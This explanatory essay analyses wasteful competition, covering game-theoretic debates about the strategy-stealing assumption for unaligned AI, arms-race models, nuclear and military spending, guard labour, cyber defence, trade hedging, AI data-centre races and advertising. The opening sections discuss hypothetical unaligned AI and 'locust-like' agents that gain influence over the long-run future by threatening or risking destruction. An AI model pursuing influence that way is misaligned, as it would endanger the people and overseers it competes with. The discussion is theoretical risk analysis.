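In *value-sensitive bargaining*, the outcome can depend on what each side fears as well as on what it owns. If one side would suffer more from a catastrophe, the other can win concessions by threatening to cause one, even if it never carries out the threat. Recklessness is a related problem. A small group that gains a lot by risking extinction bears only a small part of the loss, while a majority with more to lose has to be more careful. In both cases, the destruction of value is mostly potential.

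The last item on Christiano's list, *other preferences*, is that people want things besides influence over the long-run future. If the humans spend half of their 99 units on living well while the AI invests its whole unit, the humans invest only 49.5 units, and the AI's share of total investment is about 2 percent instead of 1. The humans could prevent this only by giving up that spending, so they lose either some of their share or some of what they wanted the resources for.

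Christiano answers by considering only people's preferences about the long term. Someone who cares little about the far future then counts as a small player in it, which gives unaligned AI a one-time advantage but leaves the later competition unchanged. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has criticized the argument for years, called this too glib in the comments below the essay. People might decide after more thought that they should have cared more about the long term, and by then the one-time advantage could have deprived them of much of the universe's potential value. The advantage is also one-time only if humans then save at the same rate as the AI. If they consume half of their holdings every year, their share keeps falling.

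### A threat that only one side will make

Dai later devised a small game to show that copying can fail even between players who care only about outcomes. At most one of the two players, A and B, can win. A gets 3 if A wins, 2 if B wins and 0 if both lose. B gets 3 if B wins and 0 otherwise. So A would be fairly content if B won, while B is indifferent between A winning and both losing.

A moves first and can press a button that ends the game, with a 60 percent chance that A wins and a 40 percent chance that both lose. A can also pass, or surrender and let B win. If A passes, B gets the same three options, but pressing the button now gives B the 60 percent chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

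The solution works backward from B's choice. If B gets the button, pressing it is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press. A can foresee this. For A, pressing first is worth 1.8, passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders and B wins without either of them pressing the button.

Both players have the same button, so in a sense A can copy anything B could do. A gives up because it cares more about avoiding the disaster. No value is destroyed, and the outcome is efficient because B gets the most it could, so any change would hurt B. Christiano's second premise can therefore hold while one side gets the entire share. Strategy-stealing needs a unit-sum game, and this is not one, since both players can lose.

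B is better placed than A even when B moves first, so A's loss isn't due only to the order of moves. If B passes, A will also pass, because an even chance of 3 or 2 is worth 2.5 to A. That gives B 1.5, which is less than the 1.8 it gets from pressing at once, so B presses. A then expects 1.2 and B expects 1.8. In this version value is actually destroyed, because there is a 40 percent chance that everything is lost.

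The game shows that a willingness to risk destruction can be an advantage that a more cautious side cannot copy. It is a constructed example, and its payoffs don't indicate how often real rivals are in this position. It also differs from the burning in contest models, because neither player spends anything.

### The dispute over unit-sum games

Dai presented the game in an exchange with Greenblatt and others. He was puzzled that strategy-stealing was so influential among people who work on AI safety, given that the world in general, and technological races in particular, are plainly not zero-sum. (Subtracting 1/n from each of n players' shares turns a unit-sum game into a zero-sum one, so the two are mathematically equivalent.) Another participant agreed and said people often cite the assumption as though someone had proved it.

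Greenblatt's defence is that if alignment is almost completely solved, the situation is *mostly* unit-sum for people who care chiefly about the long run. They want long-run resources, whose total is nearly fixed, so one side's gain is roughly another's loss. He allows a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a disturbance in space would spread and destroy everything it reached. A group with few resources might be able to trigger it.

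Dai gave three reasons for doubting that the exceptions are few. First, a race to settle space may resemble an overused commons, as the economist Robin Hanson has argued, because each side uses up resources to claim more than the others. Second, large wars could destroy much of what there is to divide, and the possibility of war lets the less altruistic side threaten mutual destruction. Third, some ways of using matter may become more valuable the more of it is in one place. If value grew with the square of mass, for example, two owners with half each would together get only half of what a single owner could, so dividing the universe evenly would lose value even if nobody used up resources competing for it.

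Greenblatt thought it possible but fairly unlikely that rivals would burn a large share of resources in space. He expected negotiation to be easy, given the values he thought the parties were likely to have. He also believed that burning more would not gain them much more territory, since a very small fraction of resources would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to the highest possible speed. If so, even rivals who never negotiated would burn little. He said he was not very confident and had not looked into the question seriously.

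If burning buys no territory, the long run is close to unit-sum, and the strategy-stealing argument applies to it more or less as Taylor stated it. If burning does buy territory and only negotiation prevents the burning, the underlying game is not unit-sum. Dai pointed out that easy negotiation doesn't restore the argument. In the button game, for example, negotiation can save all of the value and still give most of it to the side more willing to threaten destruction.

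Dai described two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by consuming what they own. If the second galaxy is divided in proportion to the amounts consumed, each player burns a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what it started with. Each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy instead of a whole one. This is the fixed-prize contest with r = 1, so the result follows directly from the assumption that territory is divided in proportion to spending. Greenblatt doubts this assumption. Their disagreement is therefore largely about physics, and neither settled it.

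Another participant defended strategy-stealing as a way of thinking, saying that people who invoke it usually want to know the specific reasons it might fail in a given case and how much each one matters. The same participant counted only two of Christiano's eleven failures as departures from the unit-sum condition. That count may well be fair, but a single such departure could account for most of the loss.

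### Rivals who want to burn

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith contrasts negative-sum competition with failures of the strategy-stealing assumption, in which some values lose ground to others even if no value is wasted. He considers such failures the harder problem.

He illustrates copying with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Until the end, both need money, factories, weapons and territory. They differ only in what they finally build, so neither set of values is a handicap in the competition. Both may also be tempted to burn galaxies in a race for more galaxies, but both would regret losing the resources, so they have a reason to agree not to.

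*Locust-like values* remove that reason. An agent with such values wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and has no other use for them. Carlsmith imagines it arriving in a new galaxy and burning all of it to reach the next one 1 percent faster. The utilitarian could match this speed only by destroying the resources it came for. No treaty against the burning is possible either, because the locust-like agent wants the burning itself. A treaty limiting weapons would fail for the same reason if the agent values building them for their own sake.

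The production model can put rough numbers on this. Take the two rivals with 50 units each who keep 25 when r = 1 and all output is contestable, and suppose that one of them values a unit spent on the contest as much as a unit used in any other way. That rival gives up nothing by arming and wins a larger share, so it spends all 50. The other rival does best by spending about 21, which leaves it with 29 percent of a pool of 29 units, or about 8.6. It has lost both share and value, so a single rival can cause both of Carlsmith's problems at once, even though they are distinct.

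The result would be completely different if neither side could take anything from the other. The locust-like side would burn its own 50 units and the ordinary side would keep all of its own. The danger of such values therefore depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to take or destroy something compared with protecting it. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence will have the advantage in space at perhaps 80 percent, and concluded that leaving locust-like agents entirely unchecked might lose about 20 percent of the value in expectation. The 20 percent figure assumes that everything is lost if defence lacks the advantage, and the 80 percent is a personal guess.

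People also disagree about whether locust-like agents will exist. Greenblatt thinks strongly locust-like values are not that likely. Carlsmith worries that competition itself could produce them, since an agent that comes to value growth and power for their own sake may have a slight edge over one that values them only as a means to other ends. The obvious remedy is to forbid the creation of such agents or to keep them from growing strong. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of this, but it frightens him, because whoever had the power to enforce it could also use that power for tyranny or to stop the world from changing.

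### What the defenders accept

Much of the disagreement comes from two readings of the assumption. The essay defines it as the claim that humans can gain a similar amount of flexible influence. A stronger version adds that the universe and human values are such that a similar amount of influence leads to an acceptable outcome. Christiano wrote in the comments that he wanted to be able to argue that a given AI would lead to an acceptable outcome "under a strategy-stealing assumption", and Dai asked whether he meant the stronger version. Dai thought that people, himself included, were switching between the two, and suggested giving them different names.

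Burning is an objection only to the stronger version of the strategy-stealing assumption. The 99 divided human groups each gain exactly as much influence as the AI does, so the assumption as defined holds, yet they end up with 1 percent of what they started with. Defenders of the narrow version can accept that this could happen, and Christiano's list includes cases where people can keep their influence only by making large sacrifices.

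Christiano and Greenblatt both deny that the long-run loss will be large. They can't infer this from the possibility of copying, because copying does not limit how much competitors spend. Christiano relies on groups eventually reaching efficient agreements and on the near term being a tiny part of the whole. Greenblatt relies on negotiation being easy and on burning extra resources having little effect on who gets which stars.

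## Arms, security and hedging against rivals

Military spending is a good place to start measuring how much rivals waste in practice, because governments publish figures for it. In the contest models, every side arms partly to take something. Many governments say they arm only out of fear, but fear alone can lead to much the same spending.

### The security dilemma

A *security dilemma* exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A country that buys tanks to repel an invasion could also use them to invade. Its neighbour cannot be sure which the country intends, so the neighbour buys tanks as well, and the first country now has more to fear than before.

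The two groups with 50 units each can represent two such countries. They keep 45 each if both spend 5 on arms and 30 each if both spend 20. If only one spends 20, it ends up with 50 and the other with 25. Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that researchers often treat arming as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither armed. The example fits because spending 20 instead of 5 leaves a country with 50 rather than 45 if its rival spends 5, and with 30 rather than 25 if its rival spends 20.

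Now suppose that neither country wants the other's land. Ruling a hostile population is expensive, so a country that outspends its neighbour ends up with 40 instead of 50. Each country now does best to stay lightly armed if its neighbour does, so both can stay at 45 without any agreement. But each has to guess what the other will do. If a country thinks its neighbour will arm heavily with probability p, it can expect 45 − 20p from staying lightly armed and 40 − 10p from arming heavily. It will arm heavily once p is above one half, even though it does not want its neighbour's land.

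If attack becomes easier, much less fear is enough. Suppose a lightly armed country that faces a heavily armed one keeps only 10 units instead of 25. It will then arm once p is above 20 percent. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma gets worse as attack gets easier, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, take his article as their starting point. (This is Ben Garfinkel, a different person from the Michelle Garfinkel who wrote with Skaperdas on the contest models.)

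### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote down the best-known model of an arms race. Call the two sides' arms x and y. If the sides are alike, each side's arms change over time according to

dx/dt = a·y − m·x + g
dy/dt = a·x − m·y + g

The reaction a measures how strongly a side responds to its rival's arms. The fatigue m measures how much its own arms hold it back, for example because taxpayers tire of paying for them. The grievance g is what pushes a side to arm even against a rival with no arms at all. Spending stops changing when both lines equal zero, which happens at

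x = y = g / (m − a)

With g = 1 and m = 1, each side spends 2 when the reaction is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. Spending grows fivefold, but the two sides are as evenly matched as before. If each produces 50 units, the burned fraction rises from 4 to 20 percent. At a reaction of 0.95, each side spends 20. At 1 or above there is no resting point, and spending grows until something outside the equations stops it.

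The climb is slow. If each side adjusts once a year, spending 1 plus 0.9 times what its rival spent the year before, each side's spending rises from 2 to 2.8 after one year, about 7.2 after ten and about 9 after twenty. An observer might look for a new provocation behind each increase, but a single change in how strongly the two sides react caused them all.

In the equations, a country with no grievance still arms in response to a rival that has one. Suppose one side has a grievance of 1 and the other has none. At a reaction of 0.5, the first spends about 1.33 and the second 0.67. At 0.9, they spend about 5.3 and 4.7, so their spending is nearly equal. Smith mentions that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them would be stable. For example, if each country has a grievance of 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each of the others, any two alone would settle at 2.5 each,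 but three would never settle because each reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2.

Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and a comparison with Tullock's contest supports him. A side in Richardson's model answers every increase in its rival's spending with an increase of its own, whereas a side that works out its best reply in Tullock's contest eventually spends less as its rival spends more. When two rivals compete for a prize of 100 at r = 1, the best reply to a rival's spending of y is √(100y) − y. That is 25 if the rival spends 25, but it falls to 24 if the rival spends 36, to 16 if the rival spends 64, and to nothing if the rival spends 100.

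The evidence that countries follow either pattern is thin. Richardson took the exponential growth over 1908–14 in the military spending of the two alliances that went to war in 1914 as support for his model. But spending can grow that way for purely domestic reasons, such as a powerful arms industry, or because both sides are responding to a third country. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. The best case is India and Pakistan, whose spending over 1962–97 showed a fairly steady pattern of action and reaction. That pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

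Some governments have announced a policy of sizing their forces in response to their rivals'. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Two countries could not have followed this rule at once, because each fleet would have had to be larger than the other.

The remedy for wasteful arms spending depends on its cause. If budgets rise because generals and manufacturers want them to, the money may be as wasted as in an arms race, but a rival's restraint will not bring the budgets down.

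### Warheads

The U.S. nuclear stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet Union had fewer than 10,000 that year and peaked at 40,159 in 1986, according to TIME's *A Timeline of Nuclear Disarmament*. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives slightly higher peaks of 31,700 for the United States, in 1966, and more than 40,700 for the Soviet Union.

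Measured by warheads, the American and Soviet shares changed during the Cold War arms race. In 1967 the United States held more than three quarters of the two countries' total. By 1986 the Soviet stockpile was larger than the American one had ever been. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the American lead during the build-up at six to ten years.

However, warheads are a poor measure of influence. A country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from being able to destroy them twice, and it is hard to name anything the Soviet Union gained by passing the American total. On that view, each country's share of world influence changed much less than its share of warheads, and most of the later warheads achieved nothing.

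The book *Atomic Audit* estimates that the United States spent $5.48 trillion (in 1996 dollars) on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, about 29 percent of its military spending in those years, according to *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. That is roughly $96 billion a year. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, calls $5.5 trillion a minimum because data on some programmes are missing. The total also covers compensation for victims and the clean-up of contaminated land. These costs are closer to plain destruction than to burning, though they too would have been smaller with a smaller arsenal.

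Schwartz (1998) notes in *Atomic Audit* that some observers take the absence of a third world war as proof that nuclear weapons were a prudent and cost-effective answer to the Soviet threat, and that as early as 1950 people thought of them as relatively cheap. If they replaced larger armies, savings on other arms offset some of the $5.48 trillion spent on them.

By a rough calculation, if a third world war would have cost the United States $50 trillion, the whole programme had to lower the chance of such a war by at least 11 percentage points over 57 years to pay for itself. Many people would accept that it did, and a larger estimate of the damage would lower the threshold. But the calculation treats the arsenal as a single purchase. The first few hundred warheads may have provided nearly all the deterrence, in which case the next 30,000 need a separate justification. It is also impossible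 to tell from one peaceful outcome how much was due to deterrence and how much to luck.

The later reductions come closest to a real test of equal cuts. By September 2023 the American stockpile had fallen to 3,748 warheads, 88 percent below its 1967 peak of about 31,000, and the Soviet and then Russian stockpile had also fallen a long way. No nuclear attack followed, which suggests that deterrence does not require anything like 31,000 warheads. The test is imperfect because much of the reduction came after the Soviet Union collapsed, and relations in the 1990s were unlike those of 1967.

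Nuclear weapons now take a smaller part of military budgets. *Premeditated* (2026), a report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), estimates that the nuclear-armed countries spent $118.8 billion on them in 2025, about 4 percent of the world's military spending. It puts the American share at 7 percent of the military budget, far below the 29 percent in *Atomic Audit*, although the two figures probably cover different things.

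### Military spending as a share of output

The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, according to *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). Spending rose for the eleventh year in a row, to the highest figure the institute has recorded. After inflation, it was 41 percent higher than in 2016.

Record dollar totals are a poor measure of the burned fraction, because a world that produces more can spend more on arms without giving up a larger share of its output. Military spending took 2.5 percent of world output in 2025, up from 2.2 percent in 2016. At 2.2 percent, the world would have spent about $350 billion less in 2025. So most of the 41 percent increase in spending came from economic growth, and a smaller part came from countries spending a larger share of their output on arms.

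The burden has not risen steadily either. SIPRI notes that 2.5 percent is the highest level since 2009, so the burden fell after that year before it climbed again. The table gives figures for some large spenders, and those for China, Russia, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia are estimates.

| Country | Military spending, 2025 | Share of output, 2016 | Share of output, 2025 | Real change in spending, 2016–25 |
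|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | 3.4% | 3.1% | +11% |
| China | $336 billion | 1.7% | 1.7% | +62% |
| Russia | $190 billion | 5.4% | 7.5% | +96% |
| Germany | $114 billion | 1.1% | 2.3% | +118% |
| India | $92 billion | 2.5% | 2.3% | +39% |
| Ukraine | $84 billion | 3.7% | 40% | +1,501% |
| Saudi Arabia | $83 billion | 9.2% | 6.5% | +12% |

China raised its military spending by 62 percent, but its military burden, meaning spending as a share of GDP, did not rise. The American and Indian burdens fell, even though the United States names China as a country it wants to deter and India fought a short conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. This is hard to reconcile with a general arms spiral. In Richardson's model, most pairs of countries seem to be well within the range where spending stabilizes.

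Europe looks more like his model. Military spending rose steeply among Russia's neighbours and their allies after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Poland spent 4.5 percent of its output on its military in 2025, up from 1.9 percent in 2016, and Germany passed 2 percent for the first time since 1990. SIPRI attributes Japan's build-up to worries about China and North Korea, and much of Morocco's and Algeria's spending to the long quarrel between them.

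Some of the planned growth may not be military. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to aim to spend 5 percent of output by 2035, but up to 1.5 points of that can be loosely defined security-related spending. Military Times' *Global military spending surges and reaches record high* (2026) reports that SIPRI's researchers fear "creative accounting" and point to Italy's reported attempt to count a bridge to Sicily. A bridge passes the by-product test because people can drive over it, so counting it as military spending would overstate the waste.

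In the two-sided contest model with r = 1, Ukraine's military spending of 40 percent of GDP corresponds to a contestable fraction of 80 percent, which could plausibly describe a country fighting off an invasion. The fraction for the world as a whole is about 5 percent. The war also fits the paradox of power, in which the poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into the struggle. SIPRI's figures imply that Russia's economy is about twelve times the size of Ukraine's, but Russia spends only 2.3 times as much on its military. The gap in military resources is narrower still, because SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor.

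The contrast between 2.5 and 40 percent is also the best argument that peacetime arms can be worth their price. A war that takes 40 percent of output a year for four years uses as much as 80 years of spending an extra 2 percent on arms. If the extra spending prevents such wars, it pays for itself when they would otherwise come more often than about once in 80 years, even without counting deaths and ruined cities.

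That argument works for each country separately, but the countries may still be wasting money together, because each side's weapons mostly deter the use of the other's. Two countries that each spend 4 percent may be no safer than if both had spent 2 percent. They may also be less safe, or much safer, depending on how attack and defence compare.

### When more arms make both sides safer

One common measure of the offence-defence balance is the ratio of the cost of attack to the cost of defence. If a country has to spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is three to one in the defender's favour. Armies have long used a similar rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through.

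A single ratio is adequate only if the scale of the conflict makes no difference, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that scale can matter. A wall along half of a defender's border is almost useless, because the attacker goes around it. A wall twice as long covers the whole border, so the second half of the money does far more than the first. The French built the Maginot Line along part of their eastern border and left the Belgian frontier open, at least partly because of the cost, and the German army came through Belgium in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have fared notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

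In their model of an invasion, an attacker and a defender have ground forces along a border. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces at a few points, but only a limited number of soldiers and vehicles can be useful in one place. Suppose the border has ten points, at most one unit of force fits at each point, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through.

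If each side has 1 unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point, and the attacker gets 0.8 units through. With 2 units each, 1.2 units get through, and with 4 units each, 0.8 do. With 5 units each, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can no longer send more than twice that against any of them. Equal growth helps the attacker at first, because it has more to send through the gaps, and later helps the defender, as the gaps are filled.

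This complicates the equal-cut test. If both countries cut their forces from 2 units to 1, they save money and each is harder to invade. If they cut from 5 units to 2, they also save money, but a secure border becomes open. A treaty that requires equal reductions could therefore make war more likely if it removes the wrong kind or amount of forces. Money spent on complete coverage is also a poor example of waste, even when a rival spends just as much.

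The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover everything and being hard to beat wherever they do. Garfinkel and Dafoe think these conditions may hold for defence against drone swarms but are unlikely to hold for missile defence. Their invasion model is deliberately simple, but they report that it gives the same pattern when they relax its assumptions, for instance by letting reinforcements arrive.

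*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence is strong, because they can deter attacks cheaply and keep the peace. They do worst when the attacker has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter each other, and the wars that happen anyway are large and long. When attack is very strong, wars are more likely but also shorter and less destructive, so states end up better off than when the attacker's advantage is moderate.

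That is an exception to the contest models' result that a larger contestable fraction always raises the loss. Contest formulas combine arming and fighting into one sum, but this model counts war separately, so a technology that makes war more frequent can also reduce the loss from each war.

### Guards and supervisors

Rivalry inside a country also ties up labour. The economists Sam Bowles and Arjun Jayadev call work that protects property or keeps other people in line *guard labour*. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles is a professor, they wrote in 2014 that the share of the American labour force doing this work had grown fivefold since 1890. They also found that the United States had the highest ratio of such workers among advanced economies and that guard labour tended to be more common where inequality was greater.

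Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, define guard labour as occupations devoted to getting work out of other workers. By their count, it rose from 19.5 percent of the labour force in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017. Local areas with more guard labour had more unequal incomes and fewer union members.

Clearly not all of this labour is wasted, since supervisors are a large part of the count. If all of it were, the loss would far exceed the military budget. A hospital shift manager checks that nobody slacks but also decides who covers the emergency room, and a hospital that dismissed all of its managers would treat fewer patients. The by-product test requires separating these two tasks, which occupational statistics do not do. Some of the growth may reflect larger organisations, which need more supervision per worker.

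We would expect the correlation with inequality if guarding were a contest over shares, because a wider gap gives the poor more reason to take and the rich more to protect. We would also expect it if supervision lowers the wages of the supervised. Petach and Wilson find some support for this, reporting that other workers' pay fell where the share of supervisors rose. This changes who gets what, and the labour used to bring about the change is the loss. But correlations across areas could have other causes, and neither study shows how much output Americans would gain from having fewer guards.

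Bowles and Jayadev point out that the murder rate was much higher in 1890 than when they wrote. That could mean that guards prevent murders, or that they are there for something other than violence.

### AI and the price of cyber defence

Rivals divide spending between attack and defence in computer security much as they do at a border. Garfinkel and Dafoe model an attacker and a defender who both search the defender's software for flaws. The attacker gains from each flaw it finds that the defender has missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each side finds them at random and independently. If each side finds 20, the attacker can expect to have 16 that the defender has missed. That number rises to 24 if each side finds 40, falls back to 16 if each finds 80, and reaches zero if each finds all 100.

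AI tools that make it cheaper to search for flaws have the same effect as increasing both sides' budgets. The first improvements could therefore help attackers and later ones help defenders, even if neither side changes its spending. Two other effects favour defenders in the long run. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the defender can fix any flaw that both have found. And if tools get good enough to find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones, the defender can eventually fix nearly all of them.

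How much rivals waste on security depends heavily on whether the work can be finished. In Tullock's contest, a tool that doubles what every dollar buys for both sides leaves their spending unchanged, because the doubling cancels out of the ratio, and the improvement is wasted. In the model with a limited number of flaws, the defender can reach a point where more attack spending gains the attacker nothing, and both sides then have a reason to stop. So whether cheap AI labour lowers the cost of security or only speeds up attack and defence depends on whether that work can be finished, and new software keeps adding to it.

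The hopeful case also assumes that defenders keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders (2025)*, which looks at organisations that lag behind in security, points out that the benefit of rising investment depends on companies investing in defence. In the example, if AI doubles the number of flaws the attacker can find from 20 to 40 while the defender still finds 20, the attacker ends up with 32 usable flaws instead of 16. A small hospital or a town council does not take part in the race to saturation, so it just becomes easier to attack.

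The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* is more cautious about whether AI will favour attack or defence. It warns that AI built for defence can also speed up attack, and that the balance may shift in ways that are hard to predict. For example, both defenders and attackers can use tools that detect software flaws. In biosecurity, it cites one study that finds attack already has the advantage and suggests that AI may increase it.

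*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance (2025)* doubts that it is useful to ask which side has the advantage, because "advantage" can refer to how often states attack, how much damage attacks do, how easily one state can coerce another, or how much effort and inconvenience security takes. Whichever side is ahead, the goal is still to shift the balance further towards defence.

The last of those meanings matters most for burning, and a count of successful attacks doesn't measure it. Suppose a bank loses $10 million a year to thieves and spends $20 million on security. Five years later it still loses $10 million but spends $60 million. The balance is unchanged by the first three meanings, but the bank is $40 million a year worse off, and so are its customers if it passes the cost on to them.

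### Insurance against a cut-off

A country can also lose value by refusing to depend on a rival, even if it spends nothing on weapons or guards. Suppose a bloc of countries earns 100 if it specialises in what it does best and trades for the rest, and 80 if it makes everything itself. If it specialises and its trading partner then cuts it off, it earns only 20, because it lacks things it cannot quickly learn to make.

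If the bloc puts the chance of a cut-off at p, it can expect 100 − 80p from specialising. When p is above 25 percent, this is less than the 80 it would earn from self-sufficiency, so it chooses self-sufficiency. If its partner reasons in the same way, both earn 80. Their relative positions are unchanged and neither has cut the other off, but each has given up 20 units, a fifth of its income, to guard against something that may never happen.

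A careful bloc would switch earlier, because income matters more to people who have little of it. If the bloc values each doubling of income equally, the threshold falls from 25 percent to about 14 percent.

Self-sufficiency also hides mistakes. Suppose the true chance of a cut-off is 5 percent, but both blocs believe it is 30 percent and so become self-sufficient. Specialising would earn each of them 96 on average, 16 more than self-sufficiency. Neither will discover its error, because a bloc that no longer depends on trade can't see whether its partner would have kept trading. Self-sufficiency may even make a cut-off more likely. A bloc that relies on trade has good reason to keep it going, because it loses heavily if trade stops. Once it can supply itself, it can threaten a cut-off without harming itself, which gives the other bloc more reason to stop relying on trade too.

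There are usually cheaper forms of protection than giving up trade. Suppose the bloc spends 5 units a year on stockpiles and a few factories for the goods it most needs, and so earns 95 while trade continues and 60 if it is cut off. This partial hedge beats full specialisation once the risk of a cut-off is above about 11 percent, and it beats self-sufficiency until the risk reaches about 43 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, the partial hedge yields an expected 84.5, self-sufficiency 80 and full specialisation 76. The waste in full self-sufficiency is therefore mostly the difference between its expected income and that of the partial hedge.

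Western sanctions have partly cut Russia off from its usual suppliers and forced it to buy advanced components from or through countries that do not apply them. SIPRI reports that this has raised overall procurement costs, partly because the new suppliers charge more. Russia still increased its military spending every year from 2022 to 2025. If a country that loses its usual suppliers can buy from others at a higher price and so earn 60 rather than 20, the threshold for giving up trade rises from 25 to 50 percent.

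This does not necessarily hold for every good. Smugglers can move missile components because they come in small quantities, but factories for advanced computer chips take years to build, so a bloc that depends on one supplier for those chips might be left with something close to 20.

### Data centres and the fear of falling behind

Executives who spend heavily on data centres for AI sometimes justify it by saying that falling behind would be worse than building too much. Like the bloc, the company pays a known cost now to avoid a much larger loss that may never come.

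Suppose two equal companies can each build extra capacity at a cost of 10. With probability q, AI turns out to be worth 100 to the industry, and otherwise it adds nothing. If both companies have the extra capacity, or neither does, they split the market evenly. If only one has it, that company gets 80 and the other gets 20. Building therefore raises a company's expected earnings by 30q, before the cost, whatever its rival does. When q is above one third, both companies pay 10 to build and still split the market evenly.

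Each decision is sound, but together the companies have spent 20 and are back where they started. Fire insurance is different because one household's policy does not make its neighbour's house more likely to burn. By the equal-cut test, the companies would each be 10 better off if both cancelled their extra capacity, while households would be worse off if they all cancelled their fire insurance.

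The example leaves out the effect on customers, which may be the largest. Extra computing capacity can lower prices and speed up service, and other industries can use it. If the 10 units of capacity are worth 4 to users who would otherwise go without, the loss is 6. If they are worth 12, there is no loss, and the companies' fear of their rivals has led them to benefit the public. Unlike a missile, a data centre produces something people pay for whether or not a rival exists.

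Another part of the spending is a transfer to chip makers, whose profits rise when companies bid against each other for chips. The resources used in the competition are labour, electricity and materials, plus whatever suppliers spend pursuing those profits.

The waste from building too early is harder to judge. A company that would have built the same data centre two years later anyway loses only the extra expense of building early. That expense may still be considerable, because chips lose much of their value as better ones appear, though buildings and power connections last longer and can serve other purposes. The waste is largest when companies install chips that sit idle and are out of date by the time customers arrive.

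Executives' stated fears are weak evidence of any of this, because a company with excellent prospects would also be afraid of missing them. A rival's slowdown would provide better evidence, since a company that is only hedging against the rival will cut back too, while one that is investing for its customers will carry on. Even that evidence is hard to interpret. If customers suddenly want more AI, every company will build at once, and it will look like a race even if none of them is paying attention to the others. The same problem has troubled tests of Richardson's model for decades.

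## Spending on persuasion and signalling

Companies and political parties also compete by trying to change people's minds, and much of their spending offsets their rivals' messages. If two soap makers that share a market equally each spend $10 million on television advertisements claiming that their soap is better, each keeps half of the customers and neither gains anything from the $20 million spent.

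Television channels use part of that $20 million to make programmes that viewers like, so not all of it is wasted. But advertising also takes up viewers' time, which the soap makers don't pay for. If two election campaigns each show twenty half-minute advertisements to a million voters, the voters together spend about 330,000 hours watching them. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $5 million, and neither campaign has a reason to count it. People who have heard many exaggerated claims also trust honest ones less, so an honest seller has to spend more to convince anyone.

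### What advertisements do for buyers

Whether an equal cut in advertising by all rivals would save anything depends on how advertising works. According to the *persuasive* view, advertising changes what people want without telling them anything useful. If so, rivals' advertisements mostly cancel each other out, and buyers would lose nothing if every company halved its budget. Economists call advertising *combative* when it moves customers between brands without enlarging the market.

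On the *informative* account, advertisements tell people that a product exists, where to buy it and what it costs. Buyers who know more prices can shop around, so sellers have to keep prices down. If sellers agreed to stop advertising, their profits could rise while everyone else was worse off. The equal-cut test can therefore fail here in the same way it did for patent races.

Some economists argue that advertising adds something people value to a product. For example, a perfume may please its wearer more because a film star advertises it. But if the pleasure comes from wearing a more glamorous perfume than other people do, rival campaigns still cancel each other out, as spending on luxury watches does.

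These accounts predict different results when a whole industry cuts its advertising. If the advertisements were combative, total sales should hold steady, profits should rise and customers should change brands less often. If they recruited new buyers, sales should fall. If they told people about prices, buyers should become less sensitive to price.

### Cigarettes off the air

The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 2 January 1971. Some networks reported losing up to half of their advertising revenue, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, yet cigarette sales rose.

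Evidence from cigarette advertising fits the combative account. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) finds that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban, but stimulated competition between companies before it. Johnson (1988), in *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy*, lists several studies with similar results, including one that compared eleven countries. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) reports that smokers became more loyal to their brands after the ban. They also became more sensitive to price, whereas they should have become less sensitive if the commercials had been informing them about prices.

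The tobacco industry had long made the same argument. Lancaster and Lancaster write in *The Economics Of Tobacco Advertising* that the industry claimed advertising only sets brands apart and has little effect on total consumption. The industry had an obvious interest in people believing this, and the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, suggested otherwise.

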